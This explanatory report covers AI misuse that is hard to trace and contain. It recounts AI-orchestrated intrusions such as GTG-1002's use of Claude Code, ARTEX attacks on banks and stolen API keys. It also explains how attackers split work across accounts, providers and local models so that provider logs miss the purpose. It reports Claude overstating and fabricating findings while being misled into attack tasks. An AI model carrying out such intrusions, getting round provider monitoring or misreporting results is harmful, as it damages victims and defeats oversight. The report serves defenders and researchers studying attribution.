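# Misuse of AI systems that is hard to trace and contain

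## What does it mean for AI misuse to be hard to localise?

Some people use AI models to break into networks, run scams or fill websites with propaganda. Those who respond to such misuse generally want to find out who is behind it and stop it. To *localise* misuse is to identify the model, account, operator or machines behind it precisely enough to act on them, for example by closing an account or unplugging a server. The *operator* is the person or organisation that sets up and runs the AI system.

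AI misuse is often easy to localise. Suppose one person opens one account with a chatbot company and asks for help with malicious software. The company's records show which account sent the request. Once an employee or an automatic filter notices, the company closes the account, which ends the misuse at least until the person opens another. Companies ban many accounts this way. *The most dangerous attacker of the past year looked completely ordinary* (Beckwith, 2026) discusses a study by Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, of 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

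### Hosted models, open-weight models and agents

The ban works because the model is *hosted*, meaning that it runs on the servers of a *provider*, a company that lets others use the model remotely. Every request passes through those servers, where the provider can log or refuse it. Software sends its requests through an interface, the API, and each request carries an *API key*, a credential that ties it to an account. A *session* is one continuous exchange between an account and a model, as the provider logs it. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) assume in *Who Owns This Agent?* that a provider keeps the input, output, time, session and account of every call for a limited period.

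The developer of an *open-weight* model publishes its parameters (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model behaves), so anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy. When people run the copy themselves, no outside provider has a log of what they do with it. Some people use open-weight models through a provider, which then has logs as it would for any other hosted model.

An *agent* is a model inside a program that lets it take many steps and use tools towards a goal. The surrounding program, the *scaffold*, stores the agent's memory, runs its tools and decides when to call the model again. The scaffold commonly runs on the operator's machines even when the model does not. In that case, the provider receives text and sends text back, but cannot tell whether an answer about a flaw in a website is used to fix the flaw or to exploit it.

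### Changing one thing at a time

The easy case becomes harder if the person uses several accounts with the same provider. The provider still has every request in its logs, but no account holds the whole job, and a fragment of it can look like ordinary programming. The provider no longer knows that the sessions belong together. It also can't infer the number of people from the number of accounts or agents. *BOSSAI*, an analysis published by the security company Acronis in November 2026, describes a single operator who used 12 agents to target organisations in 11 countries.

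If someone spreads the work over several AI providers, no single company can have the full record. In September and October 2026, somebody attacked at least nine South Korean banks. According to Mediafax's *Un hacker a atacat cu ajutorul AI cel puțin nouă bănci*, which draws on Reuters, the security firm CrowdStrike found sessions in which the attacker used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and signs of DeepSeek, GLM and Grok. CrowdStrike named no person or state, but estimated with moderate confidence that the attacker probably speaks Chinese and wants money. It is unclear whether every breach belongs to the same operation.

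A stolen key makes the evidence misleading, because the provider's log leads to the victim's account. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports findings by Google's threat researchers on the trade in such keys. One criminal who supplied the resale service Jet Night made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly a million dollars in charges. Such services "proxy, aggregate and resell" access, according to the Google report quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, so many strangers' requests may appear under one innocent company's name. Revoking the key cuts them all off without identifying them. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims revoked their keys, and the repeated outages suggest that the service kept finding new keys.

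When someone downloads an open-weight model and runs it on their own hardware, there is no provider to refuse a request, and no key, account or outside log. Investigators can sometimes still identify the model. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* identifies two uncensored versions of Meta's Llama 3 that a Russian propaganda network, CopyCop, probably uses to write articles. But Meta cannot switch these models off, because it cannot recall copies that other people already hold.

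The last change removes the human from the individual steps. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) describes exploit_agent, a system of agents that Google's researchers found on an exposed server. It turned newly released software patches into working attacks and launched them without a person operating it. The server was connected to several hosted and local models and held data stolen from victims. Although the researchers had the machine, the set of models and some of the operator's notes, the article names no operator. The clues to the operator's identity were comments in Russian in a configuration file and an apparent interest in French media, entertainment and education sites.

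Such clues are weak. Joe Saunders, who runs RunSafe Security, argues in IT Brew's *AI is complicating cyber attribution* that AI makes it easier for attackers to imitate another group's style, language or choice of infrastructure, which used to take considerable expertise.

Fully unattended attacks are still a small share of reported attacks involving AI. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of attacks in which AI use is stated or credibly suspected, has 289 entries up to 17 November 2026. It classes 25 as attacks that the AI ran on its own, 197 as attacks in which the AI assisted a human, and the rest as somewhere in between. The list includes only attacks that someone noticed and reported, so the true share could be quite different.

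### Four things to find

An investigator may be looking for the model, the account, the person or organisation responsible, or the machines used. In easy cases, the account leads to most of the others. In harder cases, the investigator has to find each one separately, and finding one may help little in finding the rest.

*AI Hacking Incidents* records a named model for 119 of its 289 attacks and none for the other 170. If the named model is hosted, an investigator at least knows which company to ask, but still knows almost nothing about the person behind the attack, since a great many people use the same model.

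Tracing AI misuse to the machines it runs on can lead to the victim instead of the attacker. SecurityBrief US reports that an attacker entered a company's cloud environment, turned on AI services there and started up computers for unauthorised AI work.

Even when the people involved have been found, it can still be unclear which of them is responsible. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a chain made up of the developer, the operator who configures the agent, the user who gives it a task, the agent's own steps and the outside tools it uses. It argues that no single link is obviously responsible for the harm, and that attackers can deliberately exploit this. That seems overstated for deliberate crime, because somebody who sets an agent to rob a bank is responsible however many steps the agent takes. The argument is stronger for accidents.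 Chocron and colleagues give the example of a misconfigured price-monitoring agent that overwhelms another company's service, where the operator meant no harm and may not know that any occurred.

Before these incidents, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) had already raised the worry in *Deployment corrections*. They imagined a global network of agents that hunted for trade secrets about computer chips while nobody could say who had been prompting them. In an appendix, they listed "post-incident attribution" among the tasks of compute providers, the companies that rent out computing power. Most AI systems at scale run on large clusters that cloud companies own, so they reasoned that a cloud company might be able to identify who had deployed even an open-weight model. After an incident, they wanted to know both who rented the compute and who developed the base model, which treats identifying the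 person and identifying the model as separate tasks. They expected the difficulty to vary from case to case and thought that some cases might need more intrusive methods.

### Attribution and containment

*Attribution* means establishing which account, person or organisation is responsible for an activity. *Containment* means stopping the activity from continuing or spreading, whether or not anybody knows who is responsible. Either can succeed without the other, but people tend to conflate them because in the easy case, banning the account identified as responsible also stops the activity.

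Misuse can be contained without being attributed, as happened with SesameOp, a piece of malware that Microsoft's incident responders discovered in 2025. Microsoft's *SesameOp novel backdoor uses OpenAI Assistants API for command and control* (2025) explains that the intruder used an OpenAI service to relay messages to and from the malware. Microsoft shared its findings with OpenAI, which found and disabled the API key and account it believed the intruder had used. The account had made only limited API calls and had not otherwise interacted with OpenAI's models, so searching the logs for suspicious conversations would have turned up nothing. Security Affairs' *SesameOp* adds that the origin of the malware is still unclear. Whoever was behind it could therefore still look for another channel after OpenAI disabled the account.

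CopyCop, by contrast, was traced early but kept operating. An early report by Recorded Future tied the network's infrastructure to DCWeekly, a disinformation outlet managed by John Mark Dougan, a US citizen who fled to Russia in 2016. The OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025) reports that by September 2025 the network was publishing through more than 300 fake news websites, led by Dougan and supported by the Kremlin. CopyCop runs its own models, so no provider can close its account, but that is probably only part of why it has survived. Dougan is also in a country that supports his work, which makes him hard to stop whatever software he uses.

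Tracing misuse and containing it can also conflict. O'Brien and colleagues note that defenders sometimes do better to hide that they have noticed an intruder, so that they can learn who it is and how to keep them out. A provider that closes an account immediately loses that chance, but waiting lets the harm continue. Security practitioners disagree about how much attribution matters. Alon Noy of the security firm Astelia told IT Brew that AI-assisted attacks may shift attention from attribution towards detection and prevention, though he still thinks that somebody has to find out who was responsible. Containment comes first for a victim during an attack, and identifying the attackers matters more afterwards, when the question is whether they will return.

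### Who can see what

Much of the difficulty arises because different parties hold different parts of the evidence. Chocron and colleagues describe what victims and providers hold, and how investigators use legal process to combine it. The entry for cloud companies is based on O'Brien and colleagues, who point out that these firms bill by use and so know how much computing each customer rents.

| Party | What it can see | What it usually cannot see |
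|---|---|---|
| Victim | The harmful actions, the network traffic, the accounts that contacted it, traces on its own systems | Which provider, session or account is behind the agent |
| Model provider | Requests and answers, with their time, session and account | What the agent does elsewhere, its tools, its scaffold, and any text the operator alters before sending it |
| Cloud company | Who rents which machines and how much computing they use | The purpose of the work, without a closer look; anything on hardware it does not own |
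| Police | Records that the other parties hand over, plus payment trails | Anything that nobody logged; which company to ask, until some clue points to one |

In an intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, the evidence was split between two organisations. In 2026 Hugging Face detected and contained an autonomous attack on its systems and began to reconstruct what the agent had done. Meanwhile, OpenAI had noticed anomalous activity in one of its own evaluations. According to Chocron and colleagues, the attack was traced to OpenAI only when the two investigations connected, because nothing in the attack traffic gave Hugging Face a standard way to identify OpenAI and ask it to intervene. This was the case even though both companies were cooperative and nobody was trying to hide.

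Investigators can also look for evidence on the attacker's own computer. Biasini (2026), in *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, analyses prompt logs that the security group Cisco Talos collected from attackers' machines, which ran tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Unlike any single provider's records, such logs can bring together work that an attacker has divided among several providers, but investigators must first gain access to the machine.

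### Two main cases

Two arrangements combine several of these difficulties. In one, people direct a cyberattack through AI tools, as a suspected Chinese state group did with Claude Code in an espionage campaign that came to light in November 2025. A person chooses the targets and sets up the agents, which then do much of the technical work. That person is responsible for the attack, but tracing it to them may involve several accounts and companies or a stolen key. Chocron and colleagues cite a lone operator who used both Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to compromise several Mexican government bodies, which left the evidence split between two providers.

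In the other arrangement, a weaker agent repeatedly calls a stronger model over its API. The weaker agent runs on a machine that the operator owns or has hijacked, keeps track of the task, and passes the parts that are too hard for it to the stronger model. The API key may be stolen. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* reports that criminals run AI workloads on stolen API keys and cloud credentials and leave the victims with the bills. The stronger model's provider sees the agent's questions, each of which may be harmless, but not the actions that follow. If the provider revokes the key, the agent keeps running and may be able to continue with its own weaker model or another provider's.

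## How do people direct cyberattacks through AI systems?

Attackers who use an AI agent against a network generally choose the targets themselves and review the agent's results. A model handles most of the steps in between, such as searching the target's systems for weaknesses or sorting stolen files. The scaffold, the software that connects the attacker to the model, splits the job into pieces and passes each one to a model.

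In the autumn of 2026, for example, several groups of attackers used a scaffold called ARTEX. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, it gives a language model tools, a shared record of discoveries and a planner. The operator types a goal in ordinary language, and the planner breaks it into tasks for several agents. The agents get commands from the model, run them and add the results to the shared record. When one way into a network fails, they try another. The operator can give new instructions during the attack. ARTEX doesn't include a model, so the operator has to connect it to one.

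The AI may leave no trace on the victim's side. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) covers a campaign that the security company Kaspersky described in November. Chinese-speaking operators attacked educational institutions in Africa and Latin America with a different open-source scaffold, CyberStrikeAI. The model planned each step on the attackers' own server. The program they planted on the victim's machine contained no AI and only carried out the commands it received, so anyone who examined that machine alone would have found fairly ordinary malware. The operators broke in by hand, spent about a day looking around and then went quiet for two weeks. After they installed the agent, reaching the accounts that control the whole network took three to four days.

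### The campaign Anthropic calls GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code to spy on roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the main account of the campaign. The company calls the group GTG-1002 and says the Chinese state sponsors it, but does not give its grounds for naming China.

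The group had built a scaffold that split each attack into small technical tasks and passed them to several copies of Claude. It misled Claude about the purpose of the work, and each task looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic describes who did what at each stage:

| Stage | Claude's part | The humans' part |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the campaign | Very little | Chose the target and started the agents |
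| Mapping the target | Catalogued systems and possible weaknesses, for several targets at once | Almost nothing |
| Breaking in | Found a weakness, then wrote and tested a way to exploit it | Reviewed the findings and approved the attack |
| Moving through the network | Collected credentials and tested where they worked | Reviewed the credentials and approved access to the most sensitive systems |
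| Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Approved what to take |
| Keeping records | Documented every stage | Apparently handed access over to other teams |

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work by itself, and that humans supplied 10 to 20% of the total effort. It inferred this from the volume, speed and pattern of requests, which peaked at several per second. It does not define tactical work or explain how it calculated the percentages from the requests.

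Anthropic's report gives two worked examples. In one, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result. In the other, Claude worked in a victim's database for two to six hours, and a human spent five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time is about 14% in both examples if we pair the longest human time with the shortest machine time, and about 1% if we do the opposite. The estimate is therefore plausible as a share of working time during an attack. It is less clear whether it includes the work the group had to do beforehand to build the scaffold.

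Claude frequently overstated its findings and sometimes made them up. For example, it reported credentials that did not work and presented public information as an important discovery. The operators therefore had to check everything it claimed, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. At one technology company, the group had Claude search internal databases for proprietary information. In other intrusions, the group took user credentials, system configurations and sensitive operational data. Anthropic does not name the victims or estimate how much the group stole.

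The sustained activity set off Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, investigators traced the extent of the operation, banned accounts as they found them, and notified victims and the authorities where they thought it appropriate. The group had therefore used several accounts, but all the activity that Anthropic describes went through Anthropic's own service, so the company could piece it together from its logs. Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only the use of Claude. It would probably not know if the group also used other models or later returned to the same victims by other means.

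### Was this ordinary automation?

Sceptics objected that the campaign Anthropic described was ordinary automation. Attackers have used programs to scan networks and try out passwords for decades, and a simple program can easily send several requests per second. A pace that no human could match shows only that a machine was sending the requests, not that a model was making the decisions. Parts of Anthropic's own account support the sceptics. The attackers relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source security tools and developed little beyond the software that connected those tools to Claude. They also failed to get into most of their targets.

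In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, a later study from Anthropic, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) agree that the techniques were unremarkable. GTG-1002 used 30, about as many as each of dozens of attackers they rate as medium risk. But they think orchestration set the group apart. Claude ran the commands, read the results and decided what to try next, through many stages of an attack. A conventional script follows steps that its author wrote in advance, so a person generally has to take over when the network differs from what the author expected.

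The reply seems right about what would make such an attack new. It is harder to judge how closely GTG-1002 fits that description, because Anthropic's report includes no transcripts that would let outsiders check how often Claude made important decisions. The best public evidence of this comes from the ARTEX cases a year later, in which investigators outside the AI companies obtained the attackers' files.

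The two sides also care about different things. A company asking whether its existing defences would have worked may reasonably be reassured that the tools were ordinary. For estimating how many organisations a small team can attack at once, the tools matter much less than the hours of skilled labour the team no longer needs.

### A lone operator and a Russian espionage group

Anthropic describes GTG-1002 as well resourced and professionally coordinated. In contrast, one person carried out the Mexican government intrusion that Chocron and colleagues cite, splitting the AI's work between Claude Code and GPT-4.1. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI could therefore have reconstructed the operation alone, as Anthropic largely did with GTG-1002, and each might have underestimated how dangerous the operator was.

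By 2026, some state groups were automating the upkeep of their operations as well as the attacks. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes GTG-20006, a group that used Claude to spy on governments, armed forces and drone manufacturers, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. At least one of its operators speaks Russian. Anthropic says its findings are consistent with public reports linking the group to Midnight Blizzard, which the US and British governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

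GTG-20006 used AI to write its software, acquire and set up servers, send deceptive emails, control infected machines and extract data. When security products detected its malware, AI agents modified and redeployed it. People intervened mainly to revise the written instructions for these workflows. Anthropic argues that this reverses an old advantage of defenders. Each new detection rule used to force attackers to spend considerable effort rebuilding, but now, "at least in theory", capable attackers can rebuild faster than defenders can write rules. Anthropic does not say what percentage of the work was automated, although it did for GTG-1002.

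The group stole a great deal:

- It copied mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute.
- It exported the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components. It also stole a complete software development kit for a drone's vision system, then spent several days working out how the system was built.
- From a government technology authority in North Africa, it took more than 300,000 national identity records and the registry data of more than half a million companies.
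- It took over WhatsApp accounts and copied conversations from them. At least two former senior Ukrainian officials were among the targets.

Anthropic counts more than 20 organisations that appeared in the group's planning, reconnaissance or live operations. This count includes both organisations that the group stole from and others that it only looked at. It is probably too low, because Anthropic says in the same report that the group scanned the email and remote-access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations alone.

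The group broke into at least three firms that run guest WiFi for hotels, and used those firms' systems to direct guests towards malware. Microsoft had also found this part of the activity, and described the method in July 2026, two months before Anthropic published its report. Microsoft's account covers how the malware reached the victims, while Anthropic could see how the group used Claude to build and run its tools. Because the two companies had such different evidence, their agreement makes the story more credible than either report would alone.

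The same Anthropic report covers criminals as well as spies. One group, GTG-50014, consists of suspected affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters, who carried out some of their attacks with a stolen API key. Anthropic concludes that investigators can no longer tell much about who is behind an attack from the skill it shows. In its view, a lone activist, various criminals and a state service all ran campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

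### ARTEX and the South Korean banks

GTG-1002 had to build its own scaffold, but from the summer of 2026 attackers could download one called ARTEX. A Chinese security engineer who uses the name Autumn published it on the code-sharing site GitHub. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) dates the release to July, while Greig's *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’* (2026) dates it to August. ARTEX is a tool for penetration testing, in which security specialists attack a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Its GitHub page included a warning not to run it against real online systems.

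The first case to draw wide attention was the series of attacks on South Korean banks in late September and early October. CrowdStrike's *Unknown Threat Actor Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Target South Korean Finance* (2026) reports that the security company found the infrastructure behind the campaign through the attacker's carelessness. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* explains that the researchers linked the attacks to a single internet address. The server at that address ran ARTEX and had a folder anyone could open. A file in the folder pointed to a second server, in Hong Kong, where more open folders held the attacker's settings and AI session histories.

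These files show which models the attacker used. ARTEX ran mainly on DeepSeek v4.1-flash, probably through a reseller of API access, according to The Paypers' *ARTEX agentic tool used in attacks on Korean banks*. If so, even DeepSeek's logs might lead only to the reseller. The attacker also worked in Claude Code, but at least some of those sessions used GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, and Grok 4.6. Claude Code can evidently work with other companies' models, so a session file from it doesn't prove that Anthropic's model answered or that Anthropic has a record of the conversation. Several news reports say that the attacker asked Claude where people sell stolen Korean data, but the question may have gone to another model.

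The attacker got in through peripheral systems. The Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) mentions a loan inquiry service for brokers at one bank and a mobile work system for employees at another. Shinhan Bank reported that the breach exposed the personal information of about 25,000 customers, while Yegaram Savings Bank reported 40,000 people affected and KB Kookmin Bank 119. These three banks account for nearly all of the FBI's total of about 67,000 for South Korean financial institutions.

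CrowdStrike came unusually close to naming a person. In one session, the user asked for a résumé presenting the campaign's results and supplied personal details, including an age of 26 and a location in Guangdong, China. CrowdStrike thinks the details probably belong to the attacker but cannot definitively link them. A Reuters report in Claims Journal, *South Korean Banks Likely Hacked By China-Based Actor With AI Agent* (2026), adds that a man who answered a phone number from CrowdStrike's report said he knew nothing about the matter. CrowdStrike's formal assessment is that the attacker probably speaks Chinese and wants money, based on the Chinese-language prompts and the use of a Chinese tool, ARTEX. The choice of tool is weak evidence because anyone could download it. The résumé is better evidence because people seldom invent a career history while looking for work, though someone could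 have planted it.

Punto Informatico's *Hacker usa l'AI per attaccare le banche, ma Claude lo tradisce* reports that the files do not show what share of the intrusions the AI ran autonomously. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike thinks the attacker's own skills are fairly limited and doubts that this person could have run the campaign without AI. If he is right, AI added a lot to what the attacker could do. But this is one expert's impression of one attacker, and nobody can observe what the same person would have managed without the tools.

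### State groups take up ARTEX

Two weeks after CrowdStrike's report on the banks, Microsoft announced that a group it calls Storm-0940, which it considers aligned with the Chinese state, had been using ARTEX against hundreds of organisations since September. The group had also attacked ConnectWise, which supplies software to other firms' IT departments. It used credentials stolen from ConnectWise's cloud applications to try to sign in to the Microsoft cloud accounts of more than 2,250 customer organisations. Most of the targeting failed, but *Microsoft blames ConnectWise attacks on Chinese state hacker using ARTEX AI agents* (Greig, 2026) reports that in several attacks the group gained privileged access less than three hours after first targeting an organisation.

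Microsoft said only that the group attempted to sign in to more than 2,250 organisations, as The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack* points out. The FBI's notice seems to use Microsoft's figure, but it says that the compromise "enabled access" to that many. Microsoft also gave a rate of 2,900 sign-in attempts per minute, which was the peak of a separate effort to guess passwords at eight organisations. That effort produced more than 151,000 failures and no successes. The sign-ins with stolen credentials were slower, with a little over 200 in one burst of just under four minutes.

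Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that by 17 October another security company, Huntress, had found sign-in attempts from the attacker's address at almost 1,000 organisations, and that the attempts had succeeded at more than 300. Huntress also noticed that the attacker went through the organisations in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which looked to it like "a script working from a target list". That gives some support to the sceptics about GTG-1002. An attacker with an AI agent may still use plain automation for the repetitive parts, and anyone who sees only the sign-ins can't tell which parts the model decided.

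ConnectWise noticed the unauthorised access and suspended the affected services. Its chief executive said the company had contained the affected connections, but warned that this would not remove any access the attackers had already established inside customers' systems (Singh, 2026, *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally*). The Chinese embassy in Washington rejected the accusation. It is uncertain how the group stole the credentials and how many organisations it got into in total.

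A third ARTEX campaign gives the clearest view of a person directing agents. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a China-linked espionage group that started using ARTEX on 17 October. Over the next 11 days, a single ARTEX controller attacked more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries, including foreign ministries, telecoms companies and American defence and semiconductor firms. The controller ran mostly on DeepSeek and also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify.

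CrowdStrike recovered transcripts in which an operator gave AI agents orders in Chinese, labelled "human instruction". The Vanguard USA's *CrowdStrike* (2026) reports that these included orders to obtain administrators' passwords and to find machines that lacked CrowdStrike's security software. Sometimes the operator supplied material that the agents could not have found themselves. In the attack on a Greek government body, the agents used files the operator had provided from older leaks to read officials' mailboxes.

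The same transcripts are the best available evidence that this is more than ordinary automation. In one intrusion, the planning agents took in about 1.4 billion tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). Much of that was probably the same record, reread before each step, but a fixed script would not need to read it at all. Meyers told CyberScoop that a human attacker typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. The transcripts also show that a person was still making important choices.

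CrowdStrike told CyberScoop that about 140 of the organisations were compromised. That total includes both confirmed cases and cases where the company has only moderate confidence that the attackers got in. It confirmed that the attackers did more inside the network, including installing a hidden means of access, at only nine organisations. It is therefore very uncertain how much the group gained.

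### The FBI's notice and the spread of ARTEX

Autumn withdrew the original code on 8 October, condemning its misuse and denying responsibility for other people's crimes. The withdrawal had little effect because copies, modified versions and a commercial edition called ARTEX PRO were already in circulation. On 13 November the FBI warned in a public notice that various attackers had been using ARTEX since at least August, and that it let people with minimal technical expertise attack several targets at once. According to the notice, ARTEX produces a lot of conspicuous traffic that may set off alarms, but its attacks are so fast that defenders have little time to respond.

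The notice draws heavily on research that security companies had already published, so it should not count as independent confirmation of their findings. It reports that researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet by early November, and that the real number of installations was probably much higher. Some installations may belong to legitimate testers or curious people.

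As of 25 November, Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) listed six groups that had abused the tool, including Storm-0940 and Salt Typhoon. Microsoft says they used it to speed up their existing workflows, a more modest claim than the FBI's about people with little expertise. Both claims may be true, but of different users. Storm-0940 had been active for five years before it was seen using ARTEX, whereas the person who attacked the South Korean banks seems to have started with much less skill.

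CrowdStrike observed roughly 45 attacks by agents in September 2026 and 126 in October, with a few days of the month left. Some of the increase may be because the company knew better what to look for after studying the bank attacks.

None of the ARTEX campaigns ran without people. Rohit Nambiar of Google's threat intelligence group told iTnews that there was no evidence yet of fully autonomous hacking with no human in the loop. This is hard to reconcile with exploit_agent, which other Google researchers found launching attacks unattended, unless setting up the system and its goals counts as being in the loop. Almost no attack will ever be fully autonomous by that standard, but a few probably already are if a person must take part during the attack itself to count as in the loop.

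### What 832 banned accounts show

These are all striking cases that investigators chose to publicise. Guru and colleagues studied a broader set of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned in the year to March 2026, after automatic safeguards and human investigators identified them. The study leaves out other accounts banned in that period because Anthropic did not know their activity in enough detail to classify it.

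For each account, the researchers summarised what the user had done and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, which gave them 13,873 observations. They then scored each account from 0 to 100 by adding three components: the threat the user posed, how much the model contributed to the harm requested, and the actual or potential impact. They added the components because multiplying them would give zero to a user who had built working malware but had no known victim. The score therefore measures how worrying a case is, and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

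Most users wanted help preparing attacks. Of the 832 accounts, 560 (67%) used Claude to develop malware, and 574 (69%) used it to develop attack tools of any kind. Only 54 (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a network they had already entered, the kind of work Claude did for GTG-1002.

The share of accounts that the researchers rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. They attribute this mainly to users asking for more help inside live networks, and changes in the techniques used partly support that explanation. Searches for account names inside networks became 8.9% more frequent and automated copying of data 6.2% more frequent, while tool development fell by 12%. But these changes are modest compared with a rise of 23 percentage points, and the median number of techniques per account stayed at 16. The researchers accept that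 better detection may have contributed, since it would find more dangerous users even if their real share stayed constant.

The scoring is also somewhat circular. Guru and colleagues found that the 54 accounts that moved through networks had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 overall, and they call such movement the strongest marker of a high-risk user. But they also say their scoring gives the greatest weight to activities of this kind, so the higher average is partly a product of the method. Their result on technical skill is more informative. Skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, where 1 would be a perfect match, so the most skilled users were only slightly more likely to be the ones whose use of Claude was most worrying.

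These percentages cannot be generalized to all attackers, because banned accounts are not a random sample of attackers. The study leaves out everyone Anthropic failed to catch, who may well be more careful or more skilled than those it caught. It also leaves out banned users who left too little detail behind, which probably skews the results towards heavy users of Claude. These two gaps could bias the risk figures in opposite directions, and nobody knows which has the greater effect.

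The study also counts accounts rather than people, and it covers only what they did with Claude. Someone who wrote malware with Claude and then used another model inside the victim's network would count among the 67% but not the 6.5%. The low figure for work inside networks may therefore partly reflect which models attackers use for that work, or which requests Claude refuses, rather than how often they use AI for it.

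An attacker's choice of AI company also affects which companies can see the attack. The FBI reports that Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's, are the most common on the ARTEX installations that attackers control. An espionage group like Vapor Panda, which ran more than 200 attacks, mostly using DeepSeek's models, might never appear in Anthropic's data.

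## How can a weaker AI agent draw on a stronger model through its API?

An operator can run an agent on their own computer using a small open-weight model, and have it consult a stronger hosted model only when it gets stuck. The stronger model's host then sees much less of the work than Anthropic saw in the GTG-1002 campaign, where Claude itself ran the commands and read the results.

Take an invented, harmless example. A natural history society wants to turn 60 years of handwritten bird records into a database, and a volunteer sets up an agent for this on a home computer. The agent works in a loop:

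1. The scaffold gives the small model the goal and its notes on the work so far.
2. The small model chooses the next step. Most steps are easy, such as copying a date into a column, and the scaffold carries them out without contacting any AI company.
3. When a step is too hard, the small model writes a question, perhaps about how to convert an obsolete map reference into modern coordinates. The scaffold sends the question to the stronger model through the API.
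4. The stronger model returns an answer, and the scaffold adds it to the notes.
5. The small model uses the answer to choose its next step, and the loop starts again.

The small model has to keep track of the job, recognise when it is stuck and use the answers it gets, but it doesn't have to be able to answer the hard questions itself.

### What the stronger model sees

The stronger model receives only the text that the scaffold puts into each request. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* calls the company's interface "stateless", which means that the scaffold has to resend any earlier conversation that Claude should take into account. The scaffold can also include earlier replies that Claude never wrote, so the history in a request may not match what happened. With a newer option, still in beta, Anthropic stores the conversation, but the stored copy expires five minutes after the last request.

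If the provider logs requests, an employee can read every question from one account in order, which the model never does. But the log contains only what the scaffold sent, and the scaffold doesn't need to include the goal or what the agent did with the answers.

When a hosted model chooses every step of an attack, it needs the result of the previous step, so the commands and their results all pass through the provider's servers. Anthropic reconstructed the GTG-1002 campaign from such records. If a local model chooses the steps instead, most of this material can stay on the operator's machine, which is the main difference between the two kinds of attack.

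The provider sees far more if it hosts both models. Anthropic sells a setup where a cheaper Claude model does the work and consults a more capable one. According to Anthropic's *Advisor tool*, the stronger model receives the full transcript, including the operator's instructions and any tool results. The work is divided as in the bird example, but the whole conversation between the two models takes place on Anthropic's servers.

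### What a hundred fragments reveal

Suppose the bird agent takes 2,000 steps and calls the stronger model on 5% of them. The provider receives 100 requests and never sees the other 1,900 steps. What could an employee work out from reading all 100 requests?

The requests all carry one API key, so the employee can see which account sent them, although the key could have been stolen. If they arrive through the night at short intervals, a program is probably sending them. The bird names and old map references make the subject fairly clear, and repeated column names suggest that the questions belong to one project. The employee can't tell how many steps the agent took between questions, or whether it used the answers.

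The purpose would be much harder to establish. A society preparing a public atlas might ask how to convert map references and how to find sites where a rare species nested year after year, and a thief who steals eggs for collectors might ask the same questions. They differ in what happens to the finished map, which the small model could publish or send to a buyer without the stronger model's help.

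Whether the provider can tell what the job is for depends less on the number of requests than on which steps the small model can't manage. Suppose 10 of the 2,000 steps would reveal the purpose to anyone who read them. If the agent sent a random 5% of its steps to the provider, there would be about a 60% chance that none of the 10 was among them. But the agent sends the steps it finds hard, so the provider will probably see none of the 10 if they are easy and may see most of them if they are hard. A thief's agent that needed help with the black-market price of an egg would reveal the purpose in one question.

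An agent that leaves out too much context also risks getting a less useful answer, which limits how bare its questions can be.

*How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?*, an essay on the sources of information about AI-assisted attacks, rates provider logs as the clearest and most detailed source available. In the bird example, however, the logs show only part of what happened, even though there is only one provider and one account.

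### An ordinary way to save money

Many developers build agents like this for legitimate reasons. Large models cost more to run than small ones, and most steps in a long task don't need a large model.

In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained Orchestrator, an 8-billion-parameter model small enough to run on a good home computer. At each turn, it can choose to search the web, run code or query another model, such as OpenAI's GPT-5. It has up to 50 turns to finish a task. The training rewarded correct answers and penalised cost and delay.

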